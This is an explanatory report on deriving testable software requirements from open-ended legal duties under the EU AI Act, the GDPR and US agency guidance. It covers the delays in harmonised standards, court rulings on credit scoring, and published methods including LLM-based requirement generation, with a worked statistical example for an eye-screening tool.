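### One standard published, the rest in development

The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. A revised request in June 2025 extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too. The European Parliament's research service reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that only one harmonised standard for the Act had been published by 21 October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

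That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. A provider can therefore have a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work without any presumption that its CV ranker is accurate enough.

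The size of the task caused some of the delay. In a newsletter written before the worst of the delay, Adam Leon Smith described JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which makes consensus slow. He also pointed out that the regulator wanted standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". The lack of established methods is harder to fix, because more meetings will not produce test methods that do not yet exist. In February 2025, the Commission's review of all the drafts found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

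In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The package also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

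The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Commission found through consultations that missing standards and guidance, along with late appointments of national authorities, could "jeopardise" the start of key provisions. In November 2025 it proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that enough compliance support was available, or on fixed final dates if it had not.

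Parliament and the Council kept the final dates and dropped the link to standards. Under the Omnibus, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in standards, common specifications and guidance, and to the late establishment of national authorities. They do not show whether late standards alone would have led to the postponement.

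Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will begin even if the standards are delayed again. The recitals state only that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are ready in time. A company that needs a year to implement a standard should probably start now on its own interpretation of the duties and compare it with each standard as it appears.

The Omnibus also clarified a grace period that could matter more to some teams than the new dates. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This works well for a lift but is harder to apply to a CV ranker that its provider retrains every month, and the recital gives no test for when retraining significantly changes the design.

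### Objections to private standards

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being made. It objected mainly that private organisations were writing texts with legal effects on fundamental rights, without the openness expected of lawmakers. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems as well as technical matters (*Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). The same annex might explain how to calculate a false rejection rate, which is a technical matter, and set how much higher that rate may be for disabled applicants, which is a choice about fairness.

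The Commission replied that public authorities keep control at the start and end of the standard-setting process. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and no standard gets a presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked it. Afterwards, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. But the Commission acknowledged that it may not interfere with technical content once a standard satisfies the law. If the law requires only an "appropriate" level, very different levels could pass that check, so the Commission has less control where the Act is least specific.

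The second objection is that access to standards is restricted, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell them and copyright restricts copying. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose four such standards, mostly on toy safety, to two organisations that requested them.

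The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard that forms part of EU law, but only once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal. The reference for EN 18286 was published there in October 2026. Apart from the public comment stage, earlier drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain closed to the public because the Commission believes disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This matters most to small firms, which would benefit from seeing the missing standards early and can least afford to send someone to the committee.

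Corporate Europe Observatory also argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission had no official statistics, but cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure offers limited reassurance because it combines four groups with different interests, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, whom the committee's records do not identify. It also does not measure who has time to write the drafts.

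The evidence on particular roles is better. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants pay for much of this. Small Business Standards has received an average of €1.65 million a year for all its standards work, ANEC €1.37 million and the trade unions €366,000. The Commission nonetheless concedes that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

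The complainant wanted the same rules on conflicts of interest that apply to the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objected that these rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and therefore much of the necessary expertise. That is a good argument against a ban, but a rule requiring experts to name their employers and clients would exclude nobody.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing their work. It also encourages the Commission to press them for more transparency and suggests how. The decision leaves open whether a private committee should decide what "appropriate" means.

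### Official guidelines

Where there is no standard, official guidelines are usually the next best source. They are free, and they show how the people who may later inspect a system are likely to interpret the rules. The Commission has published guidelines on the AI practices that the Act prohibits and on what counts as an AI system.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). A draft appeared on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for the final version, but the Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only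 the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

These guidelines help a team decide whether the high-risk duties apply. Guidelines on what the duties require have not yet been published, so providers have none to consult on the meaning of "sufficiently representative" or "commensurate with the risks". The Omnibus gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to explain how manufacturers of regulated products can fit the Act's duties into their existing risk and quality systems. It also sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring a system after its release, with a voluntary template, three months before the duties start to apply to providers of recruitment tools.

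Codes of practice are another kind of official help. The Commission presents its code for general-purpose AI models as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But a code gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models.

A regulator is unlikely to punish a firm for following the regulator's own published advice, so relying on guidelines is often safe in practice. Guidelines offer less protection against other parties. For example, a rejected applicant who sues can argue that the guidelines are wrong, and a judge may agree.

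### Two rulings on credit scores

In two credit-scoring cases, the Court of Justice settled the meaning of an open-ended phrase in the GDPR after companies had built systems around a different reading.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts any "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

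In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If only the lender's final decision counted, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender generally cannot explain the score and the credit agency, which can, would not have to.

An agency's specification might previously have required little more than a correct score for each query. After the ruling, the agency must also find out how its clients use the scores, since their conduct determines whether Article 22 applies. If it does, the agency needs one of three legal grounds: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract with that person, or a law that permits the decision. It also needs safeguards, which normally include a way for people to get human review and contest the result. The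 lender can instead have its staff make a real decision, which requires a screen that shows them other evidence and lets them depart from the score.

"Draws strongly" is vague. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the Court of Justice did not have to decide how much reliance counts as strong. An agency could measure how often its clients lend to people with low scores, but a low rate would not prove that the clients rely on the score, because they may have other good reasons to refuse the same people.

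*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a phrase in Article 15, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court had to decide what the company that made the assessment was required to tell her.

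The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. A national law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

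This ruling affects more of a system's design than SCHUFA does. To explain what was "actually applied", the company has to keep the data it used for each decision and be able to run the version of the model that made it. It may also need a function that calculates alternatives, such as the lowest income at which the same customer would have passed, and a way to check that ordinary people understand the explanation. A team that stored only final scores could not produce such explanations for past customers.

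The first judgment came more than five years after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the second more than six. Companies also got no transition period. When the Court interprets a provision, it normally states what the provision has meant from the start, so a system that followed a plausible but mistaken reading was unlawful all along.

American courts have settled details of the HIPAA Security Rule in the same way, sometimes in the regulated organisation's favour. The rule requires "a mechanism" to encrypt patient records. HHS fined the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas $4.3 million after a thief took an unencrypted laptop and staff lost two unencrypted USB drives. In 2021 a federal appeals court cancelled the fine, reasoning that the centre had an encryption mechanism and that the rule did not require it to cover every device without fail. Other appeals courts may disagree, so a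 hospital in New York would be unwise to relax its encryption.

### American guidance after *Loper Bright*

How far a US team can rely on an agency's reading depends on what the agency is interpreting. *Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

The case began when herring fishermen objected to paying for the observers that the government placed on their boats. The agency read its fisheries statute as allowing the charge, though the statute did not expressly authorize it for them. The Supreme Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". It held that an ambiguity in a statute is no reason to assume that Congress wanted the agency to resolve it.

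| What the agency is interpreting | What a court does now |
|---|---|
| An ambiguous word in a statute | Decides for itself, giving the agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves |
| A word such as "appropriate" that gives the agency a choice | Checks that the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly |
| An ambiguous word in the agency's own regulation | May defer, under conditions that the Supreme Court tightened in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) |

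Agency interpretations still carry some weight in the first case. Under *Skidmore* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left in place, a court considers how thorough, consistent and well argued the agency's interpretation is. An interpretation unchanged since the statute's early years is more persuasive than one that reverses with each administration. Older decisions that upheld a particular agency action under *Chevron* also remain precedents.

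The HIPAA phrase "reasonably anticipated threats" falls between the first and third rows. It appears in HHS's own regulation, but that probably doesn't entitle HHS to deference, because HHS took the words from the statute. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court held that an agency gets no special authority to interpret words it merely copied from Congress. If HHS issued guidance listing the threats every hospital should anticipate, a court would probably follow the list only as far as it found the reasoning convincing.

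Courts could strike down guidance that adds to the law even before *Loper Bright*. In 2022 HHS advised hospitals that tracking tools on their public web pages could disclose protected health information, for instance by linking a visitor's IP address to a page about a particular disease. The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down that part of the guidance because it exceeded the agency's power. Any hospital that had already removed such tools had done work the law did not require.

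A hospital would usually still be sensible to follow HHS guidance, because HHS decides whom to investigate and overturning a fine can take years. But guidance is now less reliable as a final answer, so the team should record the statutory wording and the agency's reasons along with its advice. A lawyer can then judge how likely a court is to accept the agency's reading.

### Sandboxes and direct questions

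A company can also bring its own system to a regulator before release. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the company. The AI Act requires each EU country to have at least one sandbox operating, alone or jointly with other countries, and the Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office may open another at EU level for certain systems it supervises, including some built on general-purpose models.

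A sandbox suits questions that depend on details no general text could cover, such as how many planted errors a recruiter should catch in an oversight test. Participants who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to other people. When they finish, the authority writes an exit report, which other authorities must take into account favourably but need not follow.

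Small firms get priority and normally pay no fee, though they still need staff for the testing and paperwork. Places will probably be scarce, and the duties for recruitment tools start four months after the deadline for opening sandboxes. The report describes the system as tested, so a provider that later changes the model will have to show that the conclusions still hold.

Asking a question takes much less work, and the Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk and an online information platform for this. Officials tend to answer a general question by quoting the law, so a team should describe its system and propose a reading that they can accept or reject. An informal answer rarely binds anyone, but a dated copy is useful evidence of good faith.

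Article 36 of the GDPR requires a company to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing personal data if the company's own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. If the authority believes the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice. It can also forbid the processing, so a company should not use consultation just to test an idea.

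### Industry practice

When official sources don't settle what a provision requires, a team can look at what competent firms do. Common practice is often good evidence of what is "reasonable" or "state of the art", and departing from it without a reason is hard to defend after an accident. But courts can find that a whole industry's practice falls short. In the US case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and neither did most tugs at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held their owners liable, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

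International standards can mislead companies in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, was an obvious candidate for meeting Article 17 while the European standard was unfinished. The Commission found it unsuitable because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act and its management system has a different overall objective. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may well have good procedures it can reuse, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

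## Deriving a testable requirement from an abstract duty

After searching every official source, a team will usually still have a few words that nobody has defined for its kind of system. It then has to choose a meaning and turn it into something a tester can check. For example, Article 7 of the GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be "as easy" as giving it, but does not specify how to measure ease.

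### Six steps from a provision to a test

Suppose a shopping app asks customers for permission to use their purchase history in advertising. Its team could work through the provision like this:

1. State the candidate readings, and what the app would do under each. "As easy" could mean as few taps, as little time, or a button in the same place.
2. Choose one and write down why. The team chooses taps, because anyone can count them and the count doesn't depend on how fast a customer reads. It also records the readings it rejected and who approved the choice.
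3. Name the property, the metric, the population and the threshold. The property is ease, the metric is the number of taps from the home screen, the population is every customer on every supported device, and the threshold is the number of taps needed to give consent.
4. Write the acceptance criterion: "On every supported device, a customer can withdraw consent in no more taps from the home screen than it takes to give consent."
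5. Link the evidence, so that a newcomer can follow the provision to the reading, the criterion, the test and its latest result, and back again.
6. List the events that reopen the choice, such as a guideline from a data protection authority or a new sign-up screen.

The effect of a new sign-up screen on the withdrawal test is easy to overlook. If a designer cuts the taps for giving consent from four to one, an unchanged withdrawal process that takes three taps now fails.

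The criterion is also narrower than the duty. A pale grey "withdraw" button on a white background would pass the tap-count test, but a regulator would probably still object to it. The team can add a criterion for visibility or record that its reading leaves visibility out, but passing the test would not prove that it has met Article 7.

### An invented example: "appropriate" accuracy

Learned models need a statistical criterion, which takes more work. For example, a hypothetical company sells software that examines retinal photographs and refers people who may have diabetic eye disease to a doctor. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

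The company decides that the tool's most important property is not missing sick people. It measures this by the miss rate, the share of people with the disease whom the tool passes as healthy. It sets a limit of 5% and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit. The confidence is one-sided because the company only needs to rule out a miss rate that is too high.

The law doesn't specify the 5% or the 95%, so someone at the company has to choose both numbers and be ready to defend them. A doctor might insist on 2% instead of 5% for a disease that can cause blindness, or accept 10% in a region that would otherwise have no screening. The 95% is a convention from research.

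Suppose first that the duty applies to patients as a whole, and that the test set contains 200 people with the disease. To find how many misses the company can allow, assume that the tool is just bad enough to fail, with a true miss rate of exactly 5%. The chance that such a tool misses *k* people or fewer is:

P(*k* or fewer) = the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k*, of C(200, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ

Here C(200, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of 200. The tool passes if this chance is 5% or less, because a tool with a 5% miss rate would then rarely do so well by luck.

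| Misses in 200 | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer | Upper bound on true miss rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.8% | Pass |
| 4 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 4.5% | Pass |
| 5 | 3.6% | 6.2% | 5.2% | Fail |

The upper bound is the highest true miss rate consistent with the result at this confidence level. Five misses in 200 cases is a rate of 2.5%, but the tool still fails a 5% limit because 200 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above 5%.

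Now suppose that the duty applies separately to each of four age groups, and that each group has 50 of the 200 cases. Even a tool that misses nobody fails. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would get through 50 cases without a miss 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% of the time, which is more than 5%. The upper bound for zero misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. To pass with no misses, a group needs enough cases to make 0.95ⁿ no larger than 0.05:

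*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, so at least 59 cases per group

That is 236 cases in all, only 36 more than 200, but with 59 cases per group a single miss fails the group. Even a very good tool, with a true miss rate of 1%, would pass all four groups only 9% of the time. With 200 cases per group and four misses allowed in each, it would pass 81% of the time, but the company would need 800 people with the disease. If one in twenty people screened has it, the choice between two readings of one adjective raises the number of people to be photographed from about 4,000 to about 16,000.

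Under the first reading, the acceptance criterion could be that the tool misses no more than four people in a random sample of 200 who have the disease. The sample must come from the clinics where the tool will be used and exclude anyone whose data was used to develop it. A second criterion is also needed to limit false alarms, because a tool could meet the first by referring everyone to a doctor.

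The requirement also needs a rule about repeated tests. If a tool's true miss rate is 5%, and the company adjusts it ten times without improving it and tests it on a fresh sample each time, the chance that it passes at least once is nearly one in four. The formula assumes that cases are independent, so two photographs of the same patient's eyes should not count as two cases.

### Strictest, likeliest or switchable

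The company can build to the stricter reading, build to the reading a court would most likely adopt, or design the product so that it can switch between the two.

The strictest reading is the safest if it is only slightly harder to meet than the others. For the eye-screening tool it is much harder to meet, and sometimes no reading is strictest in every respect. For example, making the tool more cautious reduces missed cases but sends more healthy people to the doctor.

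Building to the most likely reading of each open phrase is usually cheaper, but the chance of getting at least one wrong rises with the number of phrases. If a team is 80% sure of its reading of each of five phrases, and the readings are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This strategy suits readings that the team can correct quickly and that would not hurt anyone in the meantime if they were wrong.

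A switchable design takes some extra work now to make a later change easier. The company could record the age group of every patient in its test data and calculate the miss rate both overall and by age group, while applying the limit only to the overall figure. If a harmonised standard later requires results by age group, the company will already know which groups need more cases. In ordinary software, the switch may be a setting, such as how long the system keeps a record before deleting it.

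However, five two-way switches make 32 versions of a product, and someone has to test each version a customer might run. A switch also cannot recover data the company never collected, or undo a decision already made about a patient. A switch is most useful when an authoritative answer is likely to arrive within the product's life, as with the European standards still in development.

### Writing the law as a model

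Many methods have been published, but they help less with this choice than with other parts of the procedure. In *Understanding the GDPR from a requirements engineering perspective*, Negri-Ribalta, Lombard-Platet and Salinesi (2024) gathered 90 papers from 2016 to 2022 on the GDPR alone. Only 20 of these had an author from outside computer science.

One common approach is to rewrite the law in a form that a program can analyse. In *Legal Requirements Analysis*, Abualhaija, Ceci and Briand (2023) demonstrate this on Article 33 of the GDPR. The article requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A late report must give reasons for the delay.

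They split this into two obligations, to report within 72 hours and to explain any delay. They then express the obligations in six forms: plain-English rules, an if-then template, a flow diagram, formal logic, a rule language and an ontology (a formal description of concepts and their relations). A program can use such a model to check, for instance, whether a company's written policy mentions the time limit.

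Rewriting the provision makes its structure clear but loses some of its meaning. The plain-English, template and logic versions all omit "without undue delay", so a company that knew everything after two hours and reported after 71 would satisfy all three but might well have broken the law. The plain-English version also changes "unless unlikely" to "if likely". When nobody can estimate the risk, the article still requires a report, but the plain-English version does not.

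A sample software requirement in the same chapter departs further from the article. It has the system email the company's chief information officer within 72 hours of the breach's "occurrence". The article counts the 72 hours from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, and the report has to reach the authority. These are tutorial examples, so it would be unfair to judge the method by them. Still, three specialists wrote them, and a busy team could easily make the same mistakes. Abualhaija and colleagues say that building such models takes intensive work by legal experts, and that most models capture the law at only one moment.

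In 2021, Kosenkov's group objected to deriving requirements from a law's words alone. Four legal researchers shared this objection in focus groups held over a year for *On Developing an Artifact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering* (Kosenkov, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues, 2024). They added that interpretation is not linear. For example, learning that a system processes a new type of data can make a different law apply.

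The resulting approach prescribes the documents a team must produce ("artefacts") and leaves the order of work flexible. A legal expert describes which laws apply and the obligations they impose, a domain expert describes the organisation, and a requirements engineer connects both to the requirements. The team accepts the work at four milestones: the project's scope, the applicable laws, the legal obligations and the finished requirements.

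Five researchers, three of them with legal backgrounds, assessed the approach in one-hour walk-throughs that used no particular law. All three legal researchers thought it could partly make up for an engineering team's lack of legal knowledge. One of them worried that the model might "surrogate the actual law", so that people would consult it instead of the statute. Four of the five said it could not fully replace interpretation and conversation.

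A follow-up, *Privacy by Design* (Kosenkov, Zabardast and colleagues, 2025), applies similar ideas to the GDPR. It marks the legal concepts in each article and derives 15 requirements and 13 software components from them. It compares these results with five earlier studies, which listed between 5 and 13 requirements each and disagreed on what a requirement was. Some treated consent as a requirement and others as a component.

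Nine practitioners then tried the method on excerpts from two articles. Five of them also built the model, which was optional. The researchers compared the results with model answers by the first author, who has a law degree. Such a test can usefully show whether engineers reproduce one trained person's analysis, but not whether a court would agree with it. One of the 15 requirements is labelled "appropriate measures", which leaves open the hardest decision, namely which measures are appropriate.

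### Matching a duty to a control or a quality

Other methods start from a list of things engineers already know how to build. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale, in *The Grace Period Has Ended*, propose GuideMe, a six-step procedure: audit the data, find the gaps, plan the changes, review the plan, carry it out and evaluate the result. Their example is a university that uses fingerprint scanners to let students into the library.

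The gap analysis shows that the library does not need fingerprints to lend books, so collecting them breaks the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. The planners then choose attribute-based credentials from a catalogue of 40 privacy controls. These credentials use cryptography to let someone prove a fact about themselves, such as being a student, without revealing who they are. A template records the provision, the scenario, the control and the problem it addresses, which provides much of the traceability.

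Five researchers in fields such as security and privacy engineering decided by majority which controls suited which principle. Two IT analysts who reviewed the finished requirements found them clearer than the GDPR and could trace each one back to its article, but would not accept that they were realisable without knowing the budget or the competing demands. The analysts also pointed out that the requirements do not specify how to implement a control, so only testing could show whether a system met them.

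GuideMe is therefore good at identifying a suitable kind of measure but weaker at specifying how much of it is enough. For example, one of its requirements allows only authorised people to access student records, but somebody still has to decide who is authorised.

A product quality model does a similar job for properties by dividing "quality" into named characteristics, such as reliability and usability, which a team can break down further and measure. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model for AI systems. According to Schrader and colleagues, Jessica Kelly and colleagues extended it for safety-critical products in 2024 with attributes derived from the AI Act. In the six-step procedure, a quality model helps most with naming the property. It can help the eye-screening company see that robustness to blurred photographs is separate from accuracy on sharp ones, and that each needs its own test. A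 quality model cannot specify how many errors are tolerable in either test.

### Automating the derivation

*From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes Reg2Req, a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to process a whole regulation clause by clause. The model decides whether each clause implies anything that software must do and, if so, writes one or more requirements and explains each in plain language. Reg2Req produced 448 requirements from the 398 clauses of the GDPR and 643 from the 574 clauses of the AI Act.

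Six requirements engineers from the researchers' own company scored the output from 1 to 5.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of requirements | 3.74 | 3.54 |
| Completeness of requirements | 4.60 | 4.45 |
| Clarity of requirements | 4.27 | 4.31 |
| Clarity of explanations | 4.92 | 4.94 |

This combination is a problem because readers will find the explanations very easy to understand even where the requirement is wrong. The engineers had no legal training or previous experience with either law, so "correct" here means that a requirement matched an engineer's reading of the clause. A legal expert did judge a narrower tool, XTRAREG, which covers two GDPR rights. Nair and Anish report that it reached 82% and 86% correctness against requirements extracted by experts, but they warn against comparing the two tools directly.

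In a separate survey, 25 practitioners looked at five of the requirements with and without explanations. Their confidence in acting on a requirement rose from 2.44 out of 5 without the explanation to 3.42 with it. Some of this confidence may be misplaced. Participants said the explanations clarified terms such as "undue delay" and reduced the need to consult the regulation, which risks the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. But the explanations also helped participants notice problems. They identified a concern in 59% of cases with the explanation and 40% without it.

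GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026, and a newer model would probably score higher on correctness, but it would not settle the open terms. The prompt includes a sensible instruction not to interpret the law, so any value judgment is left to the people who use the output.

*Trustworthy Requirements Generation for EU AI Act Compliance* (Siqueira de Cerqueira) presents TERE4AI, a tool that classifies the risk of an AI system from a developer's description and drafts requirements for it. Each requirement comes with a quotation from the Act and criteria for verifying it. Tests against an ungrounded model, a review by legal experts and a study with practitioners are planned. Teams should check the source of any number in a drafted criterion, because the Act gives no figures for accuracy.

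### Finding a place for the work

A well-derived requirement is of little use if nobody looks at it again. The guideline by Schrader and colleagues is meant to put the AI Act's duties into the meetings and checklists that agile teams already have. They rated each of the Act's 113 articles as high, medium or low in relevance to a team on three dimensions: technical, normative (duties on providers and deployers) and organisational. They selected every article rated high on at least one dimension, matched these with known problems of agile teams, and condensed the result into 12 items.

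The 11 practitioners who assessed the items rated regular human review of AI outputs highest, with a median of 5 out of 5 for understandability, relevance and feasibility. They rated documenting AI's influence on their work lower, with a median of 3 for feasibility. No lawyer checked the wording, and the paper advises teams to have their own legal staff review it before use.

The items specify when and where to do something, but not how well it must be done. One item calls for continuous data quality checks but doesn't define good data. A team could run these checks every fortnight and still have no criterion for "sufficiently representative".

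All these methods stop at about the same point:

| Method | What it gives the team | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR models | Explicit conditions and exceptions | The meaning of terms such as "undue delay" |
| Artefact-based approach | Connected documents from lawyers and engineers | Every interpretation in them |
| GuideMe | A privacy control for each gap | How much of the control is enough |
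| Quality models | Named properties to measure | The tolerable level of each |
| Reg2Req and TERE4AI | Draft requirements with their sources | Whether a draft is right, and any threshold |
| Agile guideline | A place for the duty in the team's routine | What counts as good data or acceptable risk |

### How derivations go wrong

The most common failure is probably a requirement that repeats the law. Reg2Req produced "The system shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4" from the GDPR, and the raters gave it 1 out of 5 for correctness. GuideMe's university example includes the instruction not to keep students' data "for longer than necessary", which is the GDPR's wording applied to students. Such requirements look like progress because they are numbered and listed in a spreadsheet. The easiest way to catch them is to ask two testers, separately, what result would count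 as a failure. If they can't answer, or give different answers, the team has copied the duty without deriving a testable requirement from it.

A threshold can also be measurable and still be worthless. Suppose the eye-screening tool misses nine of its 200 cases. It fails the 5% limit, so the company changes the limit to 8%, which the same result passes. The record usually shows that the threshold was set after the first test result, that it sits just beyond what the model achieved, and that the reasons for it mention the model and not the patients. Achievable performance does matter, since the AI Act refers to the state of the art, but evidence of it should come from other tools and from doctors as well as from the product under test.

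Broken links between legal provisions and tests take longer to notice. A developer who cannot tell why a test allows four misses in 200 may relax it to six to get a release out. When the law changes, nobody can find the tests that depend on the changed article. Of the five earlier GDPR studies that Kosenkov and colleagues compared in 2025, only three mapped their requirements to articles. An article number alone is also unreliable, because provisions can be renumbered. When the Digital Omnibus moved a paragraph of the AI Act from Article 10 to Article 4a, references to the old number became wrong. Storing the provision's text and version date along with the number is safer.

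Practitioners seem to want help with this. Respondents to the Reg2Req survey rated the tool's traceability matrix the most useful of five supporting features, at 4.64 out of 5, though they had seen only screenshots. Nair and Anish suggest re-running the tool after an amendment and following the links to the affected requirements. Since language models change over time, a second run may reword requirements whose clauses have not changed, and the team would have to separate those rewordings from changes caused by the amendment.

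A reading that nobody revisits causes no visible trouble until an inspector or a claimant asks about it. The warning sign is a date: the team approved the reading before the latest ruling, the latest retraining or the latest new customer. For the eye-screening tool, the list of events that reopen the choice might look like this:

| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New official source | A harmonised standard on accuracy appears | The reading and the metric |
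| Changed model | The company retrains it on new photographs | The test result |
| Changed use | A clinic in another country buys the tool | The population and the test set |
| Changed equipment | Clinics replace their cameras | The test set and the result |
| Evidence of harm | Doctors find disease in several people whom the tool passed | The threshold, and perhaps the reading |
| A fixed date | A year passes without any of these | The whole record |

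The date is fixed because people miss events. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale recommend regular audits for the same reason, since an organisation's data and purposes change unannounced. Schrader and colleagues suggest reviewing their guideline every quarter or so.

It is less clear who should watch for changes. Under one item in the agile guideline, teams discuss changes in regulation at their retrospectives, the meetings where they review how they work. Practitioners gave this item a median of 3 out of 5 for relevance, one of the two lowest in the set, and one practitioner argued that the subject needs coordination across the organisation. That seems right for changes in the law, which one person can follow for every team. But that person is unlikely to hear that a clinic has bought new cameras, so the team has to watch for changes in the product and its use.
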